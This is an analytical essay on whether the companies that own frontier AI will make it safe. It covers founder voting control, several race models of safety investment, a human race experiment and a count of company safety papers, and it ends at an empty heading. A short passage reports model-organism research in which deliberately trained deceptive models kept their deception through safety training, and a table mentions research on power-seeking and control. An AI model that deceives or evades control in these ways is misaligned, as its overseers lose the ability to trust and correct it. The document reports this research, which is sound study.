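# Can the companies that own frontier AI be expected to make it safe?

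## Who owns frontier AI, and why that might matter for safety

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba and DeepSeek. All of them do capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. They also do much of the world's safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through misuse, accidents or goals their makers did not intend. Alignment is the branch of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

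The people who decide how fast to build these systems therefore also decide how carefully to check them, what to publish about their faults and when to release them. The owners and funders of AI development are beneficiaries of the existing order, meaning people and firms that gain from the present distribution of wealth and power, and critics suspect that their financial stakes shape which dangers the companies study, pay to fix and admit to. Defenders reply that nobody else has the means to do the research, and that owners have strong reasons to want safe products. This disagreement matters for policy because a government that trusts the companies can leave them to industry self-governance, meaning rules, audits and promises that companies adopt voluntarily and enforce themselves, while one that doesn't has to write laws and pay for inspectors.

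### A few companies and fewer owners

Companies now make nearly all of the AI models that specialists consider important. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies working alone, or 91.6 percent, up from about 90 percent in 2024. Companies and universities made five together, and universities alone made one. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so three companies account for about 44 percent of the total. The counts come from a dataset that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. The dataset omits many models and counts minor and major releases equally, so it is only a rough guide to who leads the field, and it does not measure market share.

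Outsiders can see less of these models than they once could. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models and how much data they were trained on. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how private laboratories hold the data, computing power and engineers, and how academics find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or dispute what those laboratories build.

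Within several of these companies, control is even more concentrated. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and SpaceX (which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026) each have two classes of voting stock. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and the founders hold most of the Class B shares. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 342 million Class B shares, which give him 3.42 billion votes, compared with about 2.2 billion for all the Class A shares. He therefore has 60.8 percent of the votes (Meta, 2026) with about 13.5 percent of the stock.

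| Company | Who controls it | Share of votes | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google, Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% (27.4% and 25.3%), April 2026 | under 11% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8%, April 2026 | about 13.5% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 82.3%, after the June 2026 share sale | 42%, before the sale |

The Alphabet voting figures come from its statement to shareholders (Alphabet, 2026). The founders' stake comes from *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 82.4 percent, or 82.3 percent if the banks handling the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later announced that they had used it in full. The 42 percent figure comes from an investors'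 protest letter reported by Fortune (2026).

That letter also pointed out that only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls their votes. Meta's shareholders are in a similar position. At the 2026 annual meeting they put forward ten proposals, including one for a yearly report on the risks of improper data use in the company's AI. The board recommended voting against all ten, and no proposal can pass if Zuckerberg votes with the board. Outsiders can't tell how the other shareholders vote, because Meta does not publish results by share class. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, another shareholder proposal, asked the company to publish them.

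A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, but competing developers can still have financial ties. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. Musk therefore owns a large part of one frontier developer and earns money when a competitor grows. This may soften the rivalry between the two companies and make each less willing to point out the other's faults.

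### The argument

Critics put the case in many ways, but most of them rely on something like these premises:

1. A few companies build the most capable AI systems and control most of what anyone would need to study them.
2. Beneficiaries of the existing order own or fund those companies, and a small number of people can decide what the companies do.
3. Some safety measures cost a company revenue, time or reputation, while much of the harm they would prevent falls on other people.
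4. Owners steer a company, on the whole, towards what benefits them.
5. Customers, courts and governments do not at present push hard enough to make the costly measures pay.

Conclusion: frontier developers, left to themselves, will neglect some safety work that the public would want, and the gaps will follow the owners' interests.

The figures above support the premises about concentration and control well. The third premise is that AI safety involves large externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker), which economists know how to model. They can also model racing, in which a company develops AI faster than it otherwise would because a rival may get there first. The conclusion is narrower than the charge that AI companies do not care about safety. A company could spend a great deal on safety and still fit the description if it spent where its owners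 gained and held back where they lost.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. People who accept it interpret it in at least three different ways, and evidence for one interpretation often doesn't support the others.

#### Motive

On this version, the owners understand the danger but decline to pay for safety. Executive pay is one way this could happen. In March 2026 Alphabet granted its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, performance stock with a target value of $126 million. How much of it he receives depends on how Alphabet's return to shareholders compares with that of the other large companies in the S&P 100. Alphabet argues that spreading awards over several years discourages short-term risk-taking. That seems right for risks that would eventually lower the share price, but harm to the public that never affects the share price would not reduce the award.

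Founder control makes the argument about owners' motives harder to assess. No shareholder can force Zuckerberg or Musk to chase the next quarter's results, as impatient shareholders are often said to do to managers at other listed companies. Either of them could hold back a model for a year and keep his job. If their companies skimp on safety, the reason must be what the founders themselves want or their need for other people's money. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Axios, and at the price in its June filing it was hoping to raise about $75 billion from the public. A developer that gave up revenue to be cautious might struggle to pay for its next model, whoever held the votes.

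#### Perception

People who profit from a technology judge its risks too kindly without acting in bad faith, as parents overrate their children. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay from the early period of ChatGPT, grants that most people at OpenAI are probably not there just to get rich. But it argues that an organisation's objectives are separate from those of its members, and that revenue will always influence its decisions.

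In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, which is hard to explain if profit has blinded them to danger. One possible explanation is that profit biases founders' judgement of their own companies, so that a founder can think AI very dangerous in general and still be too confident that their own company should build it. OpenAI reasons this way in a passage the essay quotes, arguing that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, that many others are trying to build it, and so "we have to get it right". The essay also suggests, more cynically, that warnings about powerful AI serve as advertising for it.

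Both answers are possible, but if critics take calm statements as evidence that profit breeds complacency and alarmed statements as evidence that it breeds hype, nothing an executive says could count against their view. Insiders' low estimates of risk are also ambiguous, since they might reflect bias or knowledge that outsiders lack. A company's actions, especially those that require it to sacrifice something, are better evidence than its leaders' statements.

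#### Definition

The most radical version of this argument is that owners will call a system safe if it leaves their own position intact. In an interview cited in an essay in The Gradient, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described alignment as making AI systems "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, defined a related idea, intent alignment, as an AI trying to do what a human wants it to do. Under either definition, a system that obeyed its owners perfectly would count as aligned even if it put half a country out of work or gave a few firms lasting political power. The essay objects that intent alignment doesn't help when the human has bad intentions, and that it treats the question of whose wishes should count as settled when societies disagree about it.

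Defenders of the narrow definition can reasonably reply that a system that ignores its developer's instructions is dangerous whoever the developer is, so it seems that someone must be able to control AI before the public can. Engineers can also make progress on this problem. And the owners' definition of safety overlaps heavily with everybody else's, since nobody wants AI to help with a terrorist attack or escape human control. The definitions differ over harms such as lost wages, concentrated power and surveillance, from which AI's owners may benefit. Critics who raise these harms are disputing what counts as safety, and counting safety papers or staff can't settle that dispute without also examining what the papers cover and what the staff work on.

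### The case for the owners

An AI catastrophe large enough to worry the public would also harm the owners of AI companies and their families, and it would wipe out their fortunes. Those fortunes are also unusually exposed to smaller failures. A pension fund that holds a small piece of every large company can survive the collapse of one of them, but a founder who owns 13 or 42 percent of a single firm could lose much of their wealth if it failed.

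Owners also lose customers and face lawsuits when their models fail. A bank will not hand its accounts to a model that invents figures, and a hospital will not buy one that leaks patient records. The Gradient, which is hostile to the companies on most points, observes that Anthropic's product pages were full of its alignment work and that its biggest selling point was a model designed to be helpful, harmless and honest. If safety sells, even owners who care only about profit have a reason to provide it.

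The third consideration is that safety research on the most capable systems requires access to those systems, enough computing power to run thousands of experiments, and staff who know how the models work. The companies have these resources, which universities mostly lack. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went in part to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting the structure of proteins, work that Chesterman and Loy describe as conceived, executed and funded inside a corporate laboratory. They conclude that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging and checking what others produce. Rules that kept companies out of safety research would therefore exclude the people best placed to find faults. However, outsiders who lack these resources are also poorly placed to tell whether the companies have looked for faults.

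An owner's self-interest protects the public well against dangers that would harm them both, but less well when the two stand to gain different amounts from taking the risk. A new model might offer a large chance of enormous profit and a small chance of disaster. The owner and the public would both suffer in a disaster, but the owner would collect most of the profit, so the owner may reasonably accept odds that a member of the public would refuse. Self-interest offers no protection against harms that fall only on the public.

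Another objection is that private ownership may have little to do with the danger. The Soviet state owned its country's industry, and it built nuclear and biological weapons on a vast scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. In China, the state sets many of the priorities for AI and supplies or directs part of the investment, and Chinese developers are pursuing the same capabilities as American ones. Perhaps rivalry drives dangerous technology, whether between states or firms, and changing who owns it would make very little difference.

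Critics can answer that a government has to consider public order and popular support as well as growth, which gives it some reason to bear costs that a company would pass on to others. They can also say that their conclusion is about today's companies, whatever a state laboratory might have done. I think the second answer is sound, but the objection still limits what anyone can infer from bad behaviour. A company that drops a safety measure under pressure may be serving its owners, or it may be doing what any organisation does in a race. If a developer under nonprofit control acts just as Meta does, rivalry becomes the more likely cause.

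### Four predictions

The critics' argument implies four predictions about how frontier developers behave, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Companies do the safety work that improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to a question, a person picks the better one, a second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the developer uses those predictions to adjust the first model. The Gradient argues that this method of alignment is almost exactly what a firm would want for building a chatbot people will pay for, and compares it to a focus group. Evidence against the prediction would be a fault that drives customers away, has a cheap and known remedy, and goes unrepaired for a long time. Defenders of the companies make the same prediction, however, so a success here favours neither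 side. The critics' wider argument would suffer more from a large and lasting research programme with no plausible commercial use.

2. Companies cut safety work that costs revenue or time when they face competition. Such costs do exist: Stanford HAI cites research in which gains in safety reduced a model's accuracy, and testing can delay a release while a rival goes ahead. A counterexample would be a company that withholds a finished model or gives up a profitable feature for safety's sake, under no legal duty, and sticks to the decision once the price is clear. A brief and well-advertised delay would be weak evidence, since it might cost less than the publicity is worth.

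3. Findings that embarrass a company stay unpublished. This one is awkward to test, because nobody can count the papers that never appeared. Leaks, court records and comparisons with outside research have to fill the gap. Stanford HAI found that developers became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before, and that they rarely report how frontier models perform on tests of responsible AI. Secrecy about the size of a model may only protect trade secrets, though, so the missing test results are the more relevant part. What would count against the prediction is a company that reports a serious fault in its own model before outsiders discover it, in enough detail for others to check, and at some risk to sales.

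4. Companies prefer promises to binding rules. A company can rewrite its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and it cannot rewrite a statute. The prediction covers safety frameworks, the published policies in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Support for a law would count against it if the law carried real penalties, would change what the supporter does, and still had an uncertain future when the company spoke up. Support for a rule that mainly burdens smaller competitors would not, because owners can profit from regulation of that kind.

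## What economic models say about firms that choose their own level of safety

Suppose a firm has finished a new AI model and can either release it now or spend another month testing it. Releasing it now would earn the firm an extra $40 million but add a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, mostly to people who have never dealt with the firm. The law caps the firm's liability at $2 billion, so other people would bear the remaining $8 billion.

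The firm compares the $40 million it would gain by releasing early with its own expected loss, which is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it releases the model. But the expected damage to everyone is $100 million, so the early release leaves society $60 million worse off. The firm will make the same choice at any added risk below 2 percent, where its own expected loss reaches $40 million. Waiting is better for society at any added risk above 0.4 percent, so the firm's interest conflicts with society's only when the added risk is between 0.4 and 2 percent.

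Externalities can also be benefits. If customers gained $60 million from having the model a month sooner, society's cutoff would rise to 1 percent, and if they gained more than $160 million, the firm would be more cautious than society wanted. Removing the cap on liability would make the firm count the whole loss only if it could pay, and a firm worth $2 billion can't pay $10 billion even if a court orders it to.

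### A race in which every team fears the same disaster

The firm in that example has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

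A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, a few lines of algebra give the result. Call the leader's safety level s and its lead in capability L. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − L, and its payoff would then be about s − L, the chance that its own AI works. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

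s − L ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ L/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues give its chosen safety level as s = L/e, capped at 1, where L is its lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes no risk.

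Leads vary, so the average danger depends on how far apart the teams are likely to be. It also depends on µ, because a high µ means that skill matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
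| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, a close rival forces the leader to cut its precautions. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. Adding teams can therefore lower the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Adding teams never makes the race safer if capabilities are public or if nobody knows any of them.

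The model includes only the competing teams, and all of them suffer fully from a disaster. They still run large risks because each would rather gamble than lose to the other. An owner can have high enmity without hating its rivals if it expects the winner to take the whole market. Financial ties between rivals, such as Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, should reduce enmity.

The model also assumes that each added unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. Nobody has measured that trade-off for frontier developers, so the percentages are useful for comparing different kinds of race but not as forecasts.

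### Three labs and a common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving paying customers. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field, a span Gan calls the takeoff period. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer at that stage.

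In the model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

In Gan's model, when each lab chooses for itself, all three put half of their computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best rule that sets the same research share for every lab cuts that share to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

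This rule maximises only the three labs' joint payoff, ignoring both the benefits to customers and any losses outside the companies. On Gan's numbers, a lab's expected payoff under the rule is more than three times its expected payoff from racing, because the lab is much more likely to survive.

The labs race anyway, and Gan explains why by asking how much safety another month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period. For N labs, a racing lab requires a reduction of

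Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less the lab values money that arrives a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The total comes to about 8.3 percent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.5 comes from shared risk, since a catastrophe would ruin three companies and each lab counts only its own loss. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, in which a lab that gains a month takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize without making the prize any larger. Under the common rule nobody can get ahead and the labs count the whole loss, so they accept another month whenever it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent.

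The share of the extra danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or first makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds. If a lottery awards the prize, so that speed no longer helps, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap with the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will take three times the risk for the same private gain.

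These figures describe a scenario, as Gan says, and are not estimates of any company's behaviour. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest at the level that would make them choose that share. The model's result of 69 months depends on these inputs.

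The results depend a good deal on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the blame falls to 44 percent, and shared risk becomes the larger cause. Below about 11.8 percent, no contest, however strong, would lead the labs to spend half on research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's figure should be higher.

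In the scenario, a single cautious company achieves little. If one lab cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Devoting more computing power to safety also helps little. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs move everything else into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. A developer could therefore truthfully report a fivefold increase in safety work while racing harder than before. Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, since it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

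### When danger restrains the firms

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and each can see what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is level with safety knowledge or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

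In their model a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's improves. Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress adds 2 to its rate of profit growth, that its rival's progress subtracts 1, and that safety advances at half of top speed. Suppose also that the danger is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. If both race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep pace with safety, they grow at 0.5 and the danger disappears. What happens next depends on the rate at which disasters strike:

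- Below 0.5, racing pays each firm better than joint restraint does, and permanent restraint cannot last.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is stable. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to do so, and races if it expects a race.
- Above 1, perpetual racing breaks down. A leader who slows alone gives up growth of 1 (half of 2), and avoiding the disaster is now worth more than that, even if the rival keeps going.

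If the risk is high enough, therefore, the firms in this model will not race for ever, even with no law to stop them and no concern for anything but their own lost profits. That is good support for the owners' side of the argument, but the result depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader may race for ever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

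Secrecy also weakens restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range of danger restraint lasts only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because their race ends in one move, so learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners. In a long race, that information also allows a firm to punish cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. Frontier developers release models many times a year, so the long race seems to describe them better, at least until one of them believes it is close to the finish.

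### Can safety pay for itself?

In the race models, safety work slows a company down and earns nothing from customers. The owners' defenders think it can earn money. They also think companies have reason to pay for it because neglecting safety can lead to lost customers, lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and staff departures. Their usual precedent is cybersecurity, where firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks built large businesses on preventing data breaches once breaches became expensive. Advocates also argue that a company selling safety quickly learns whether customers want its product, while a charity funded by yearly grants may not find out for a long time.

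*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalizes part of this argument. In its model, one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies, whose reputations suffer when their chatbots give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, invests in safety itself and competes for customers. Investment is measured by the amount of safety training data, and each firm's accident costs fall as the data grow. The formula linking the two is mathematically the same as one economists had already used for the risk of security breaches, so the comparison with cybersecurity is close.

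Competition pushes the agencies towards safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so each invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The size of the effect depends on the number of agencies and how similar their products are. For example, the formulas give about 53 percent more safety data than the industry would choose collectively when there are five agencies, their products are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs halve when the data double. In the race models, competition makes firms less careful because they compete to be first rather than for customers.

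By contrast, the provider's investment helps every agency at once, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through fees, and its share depends on its bargaining power. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, holds half of the bargaining power, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies are still adding safety data of their own, the provider stops at a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profits. The agencies would pay it to do more if they bargained together, but each bargains alone, so none of them does. Frontier developers are providers in this sense, so they may have too little reason to improve safety even though they are in the best position to improve it for everyone.

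Making the provider legally liable might not help much. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, investment stays the same and the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability raises investment when more training can prevent most accidents. When it can't, the extra cost reduces everyone's profits and may leave less money for safety.

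Tsoy's model covers ordinary failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Ordinary failures are frequent, so firms can learn how much damage they do, and much of that damage falls on the firm that caused them. A catastrophe might happen only once, and most of its victims might never have been any firm's customers. A bank buys security software because a breach would hurt the bank, but it has no similar reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The commercial argument therefore works well for safety that improves the product, but the critics already grant in their first prediction that companies will provide that kind.

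### People playing the race

Real decision-makers may not calculate as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people recruited online into a simple race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company competing against one rival. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

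Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Two safe players received 1 unit each and two unsafe players 2 each. When the choices differed, the unsafe player received 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

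| Maximum risk of a setback | People | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among lotteries, would affect their play. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10 percent, and players in that group did behave more recklessly.

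The prizes may explain some of this. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose safety tie and earn 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who always chooses safety wins outright, and can expect to earn about 99 units even with a 90 percent maximum. Some unsafe play was therefore sensible in every group, at least against a cautious opponent.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one statistical model, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where restraint depends on what each side expects of the other. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did take more risks when both had just played safe, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses,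 and a simpler analysis found a slight effect in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The players also bore all the risk themselves, so an executive whose mistakes would partly harm the public might take more risks than they did. But an executive with billions at stake might be more careful than someone playing for £2.

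### What the models assume about owners

None of these models includes owners. Each treats a team or firm as having a single goal, which fits Meta or SpaceX fairly well, because one man controls most of the votes, but fits a company with quarrelling shareholders less well. Ownership can matter only by changing the models' parameters. For example, a founder whom nobody can dismiss may be more patient, and in Fudenberg and Koh's game patience favours restraint when danger grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety. The models give the critics good reason to expect companies to cut safety work under competition, but a state laboratory or a nonprofit with the same parameters would race in the same way.

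These models also leave out some of what owners have to lose. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm loses only its future profits in a catastrophe. Owners who also feared for their own lives and their children's would slow down sooner. On the other hand, the models assume that firms know how large the danger is. In the two-firm example above, a true disaster rate of 1.2 would rule out perpetual racing, but the owners would race anyway if both believed the rate was 0.4. Solving a model can't show whether profit distorts owners' judgement in this way, because that depends on how people think. The race models also leave out harms from which owners benefit, such as lower wages or greater political power, so they can't be used to test the claim that owners define safety to suit themselves.

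The critics' fourth prediction, that companies prefer promises to binding rules, fits Gan's model badly. In Gan's model, all the labs would do better under a speed limit that bound them all, but a promise to keep to one would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. An owner who believed the danger was close to Gan's figures would therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law. If frontier developers oppose such a law, they may think the danger is much smaller, expect to win the race, or doubt that any government could hold foreign rivals to the same limit.

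## Which safety problems company researchers publish on

Safety research covers many separate problems, and a company can work hard on some while ignoring others. The race models leave this out because they treat safety as a single quantity. The critics' first prediction is that companies do the safety work that improves their products. Published papers are the easiest evidence to check, since anyone can read and count them, although each company decides which of its results to publish.

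### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a public archive for titles containing safety terms, accepting an archive paper only if its first author worked at one of the three companies. They kept papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each one under the topic that fitted it best.

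| Topic | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including judgements people find hard to make | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers how it reasons | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when inputs are strange or hostile | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
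| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Get models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Train models to misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
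| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if its goals are bad | 0 | 0% |

These counts are approximate. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the dataset missed about half of the team's output. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies unequally. The dataset included some informal research updates from Anthropic because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the count, but its lead may partly reflect how it labels its work.

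### Safety work that also sold the product

The largest topic, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is also the hardest to classify. It began as safety research, and it made chatbots less likely to insult people or explain how to commit crimes. It also made them far more helpful, because a model that has only learned to predict the next word often fails to do what the user wants. In the terms of the race models, this safety work sped up the race. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, describes how the technique turned language models into chatbots, the chatbots made money, and the companies did more capability research.

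A critic could therefore count much of the 39 percent as product development. The category is also very broad. Conmy complained that it included almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned "aligning" a model. Excluding that category leaves 49 papers, 39 percent of which are on interpretability.

Removing the whole category would be unfair to the companies, though, because some of the work in it has no quick commercial payoff. Debate, for example, is a proposed solution to the long-term problem of supervising AI on tasks that people don't understand well enough to judge. Two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer feedback methods that already work to speculative ones like debate. This is a more specific version of the critics' first prediction, but the published shares don't show whether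 it is right because they combine both kinds of work.

### Three incentives

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company could gain from studying each topic. They considered three incentives:

- Reputation: a good safety record attracts customers and staff, and an accident can ruin it.
- Regulation: a company may have to show a government that its models are safe, or explain how they reach decisions.
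- Usefulness: some safety research makes the product better.

They left out the values of the companies' leaders and employees because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of safety topics, and they thought profit might matter more as the sums at stake grew.

None of the three incentives favours research on model organisms. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on people would be too risky. In AI, researchers build a fairly simple model with a dangerous trait and test whether safety techniques remove it. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception generally survived safety training.

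This work does little for a company's reputation with customers, who care about the product they use, and news of a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public. It might also hasten regulation by giving lawmakers evidence of danger, and a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company already knew about a fault. Because model organisms are simpler than the best models, engineers learn little from them about how to improve a product. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post disputed the point about regulation, arguing that if researchers tried to produce misbehaviour and found it difficult, this would suggest that alignment is easy and weaken the case for new rules.

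The analysis of incentives is less decisive for interpretability. Customers hardly notice such research, but it impresses the engineers a company wants to hire. It might lead to more useful models, though nobody knows which ones or when. A company might study interpretability to prepare for rules on explaining AI decisions, or avoid it so that such rules remain impractical, so the prospect of regulation doesn't help predict which it will do. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain its interest better than incentives do. If so, interpretability is close to the kind of evidence that would weaken the critics' wider argument, which is a large and lasting research programme with only a distant commercial use.

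### The forecast two years later

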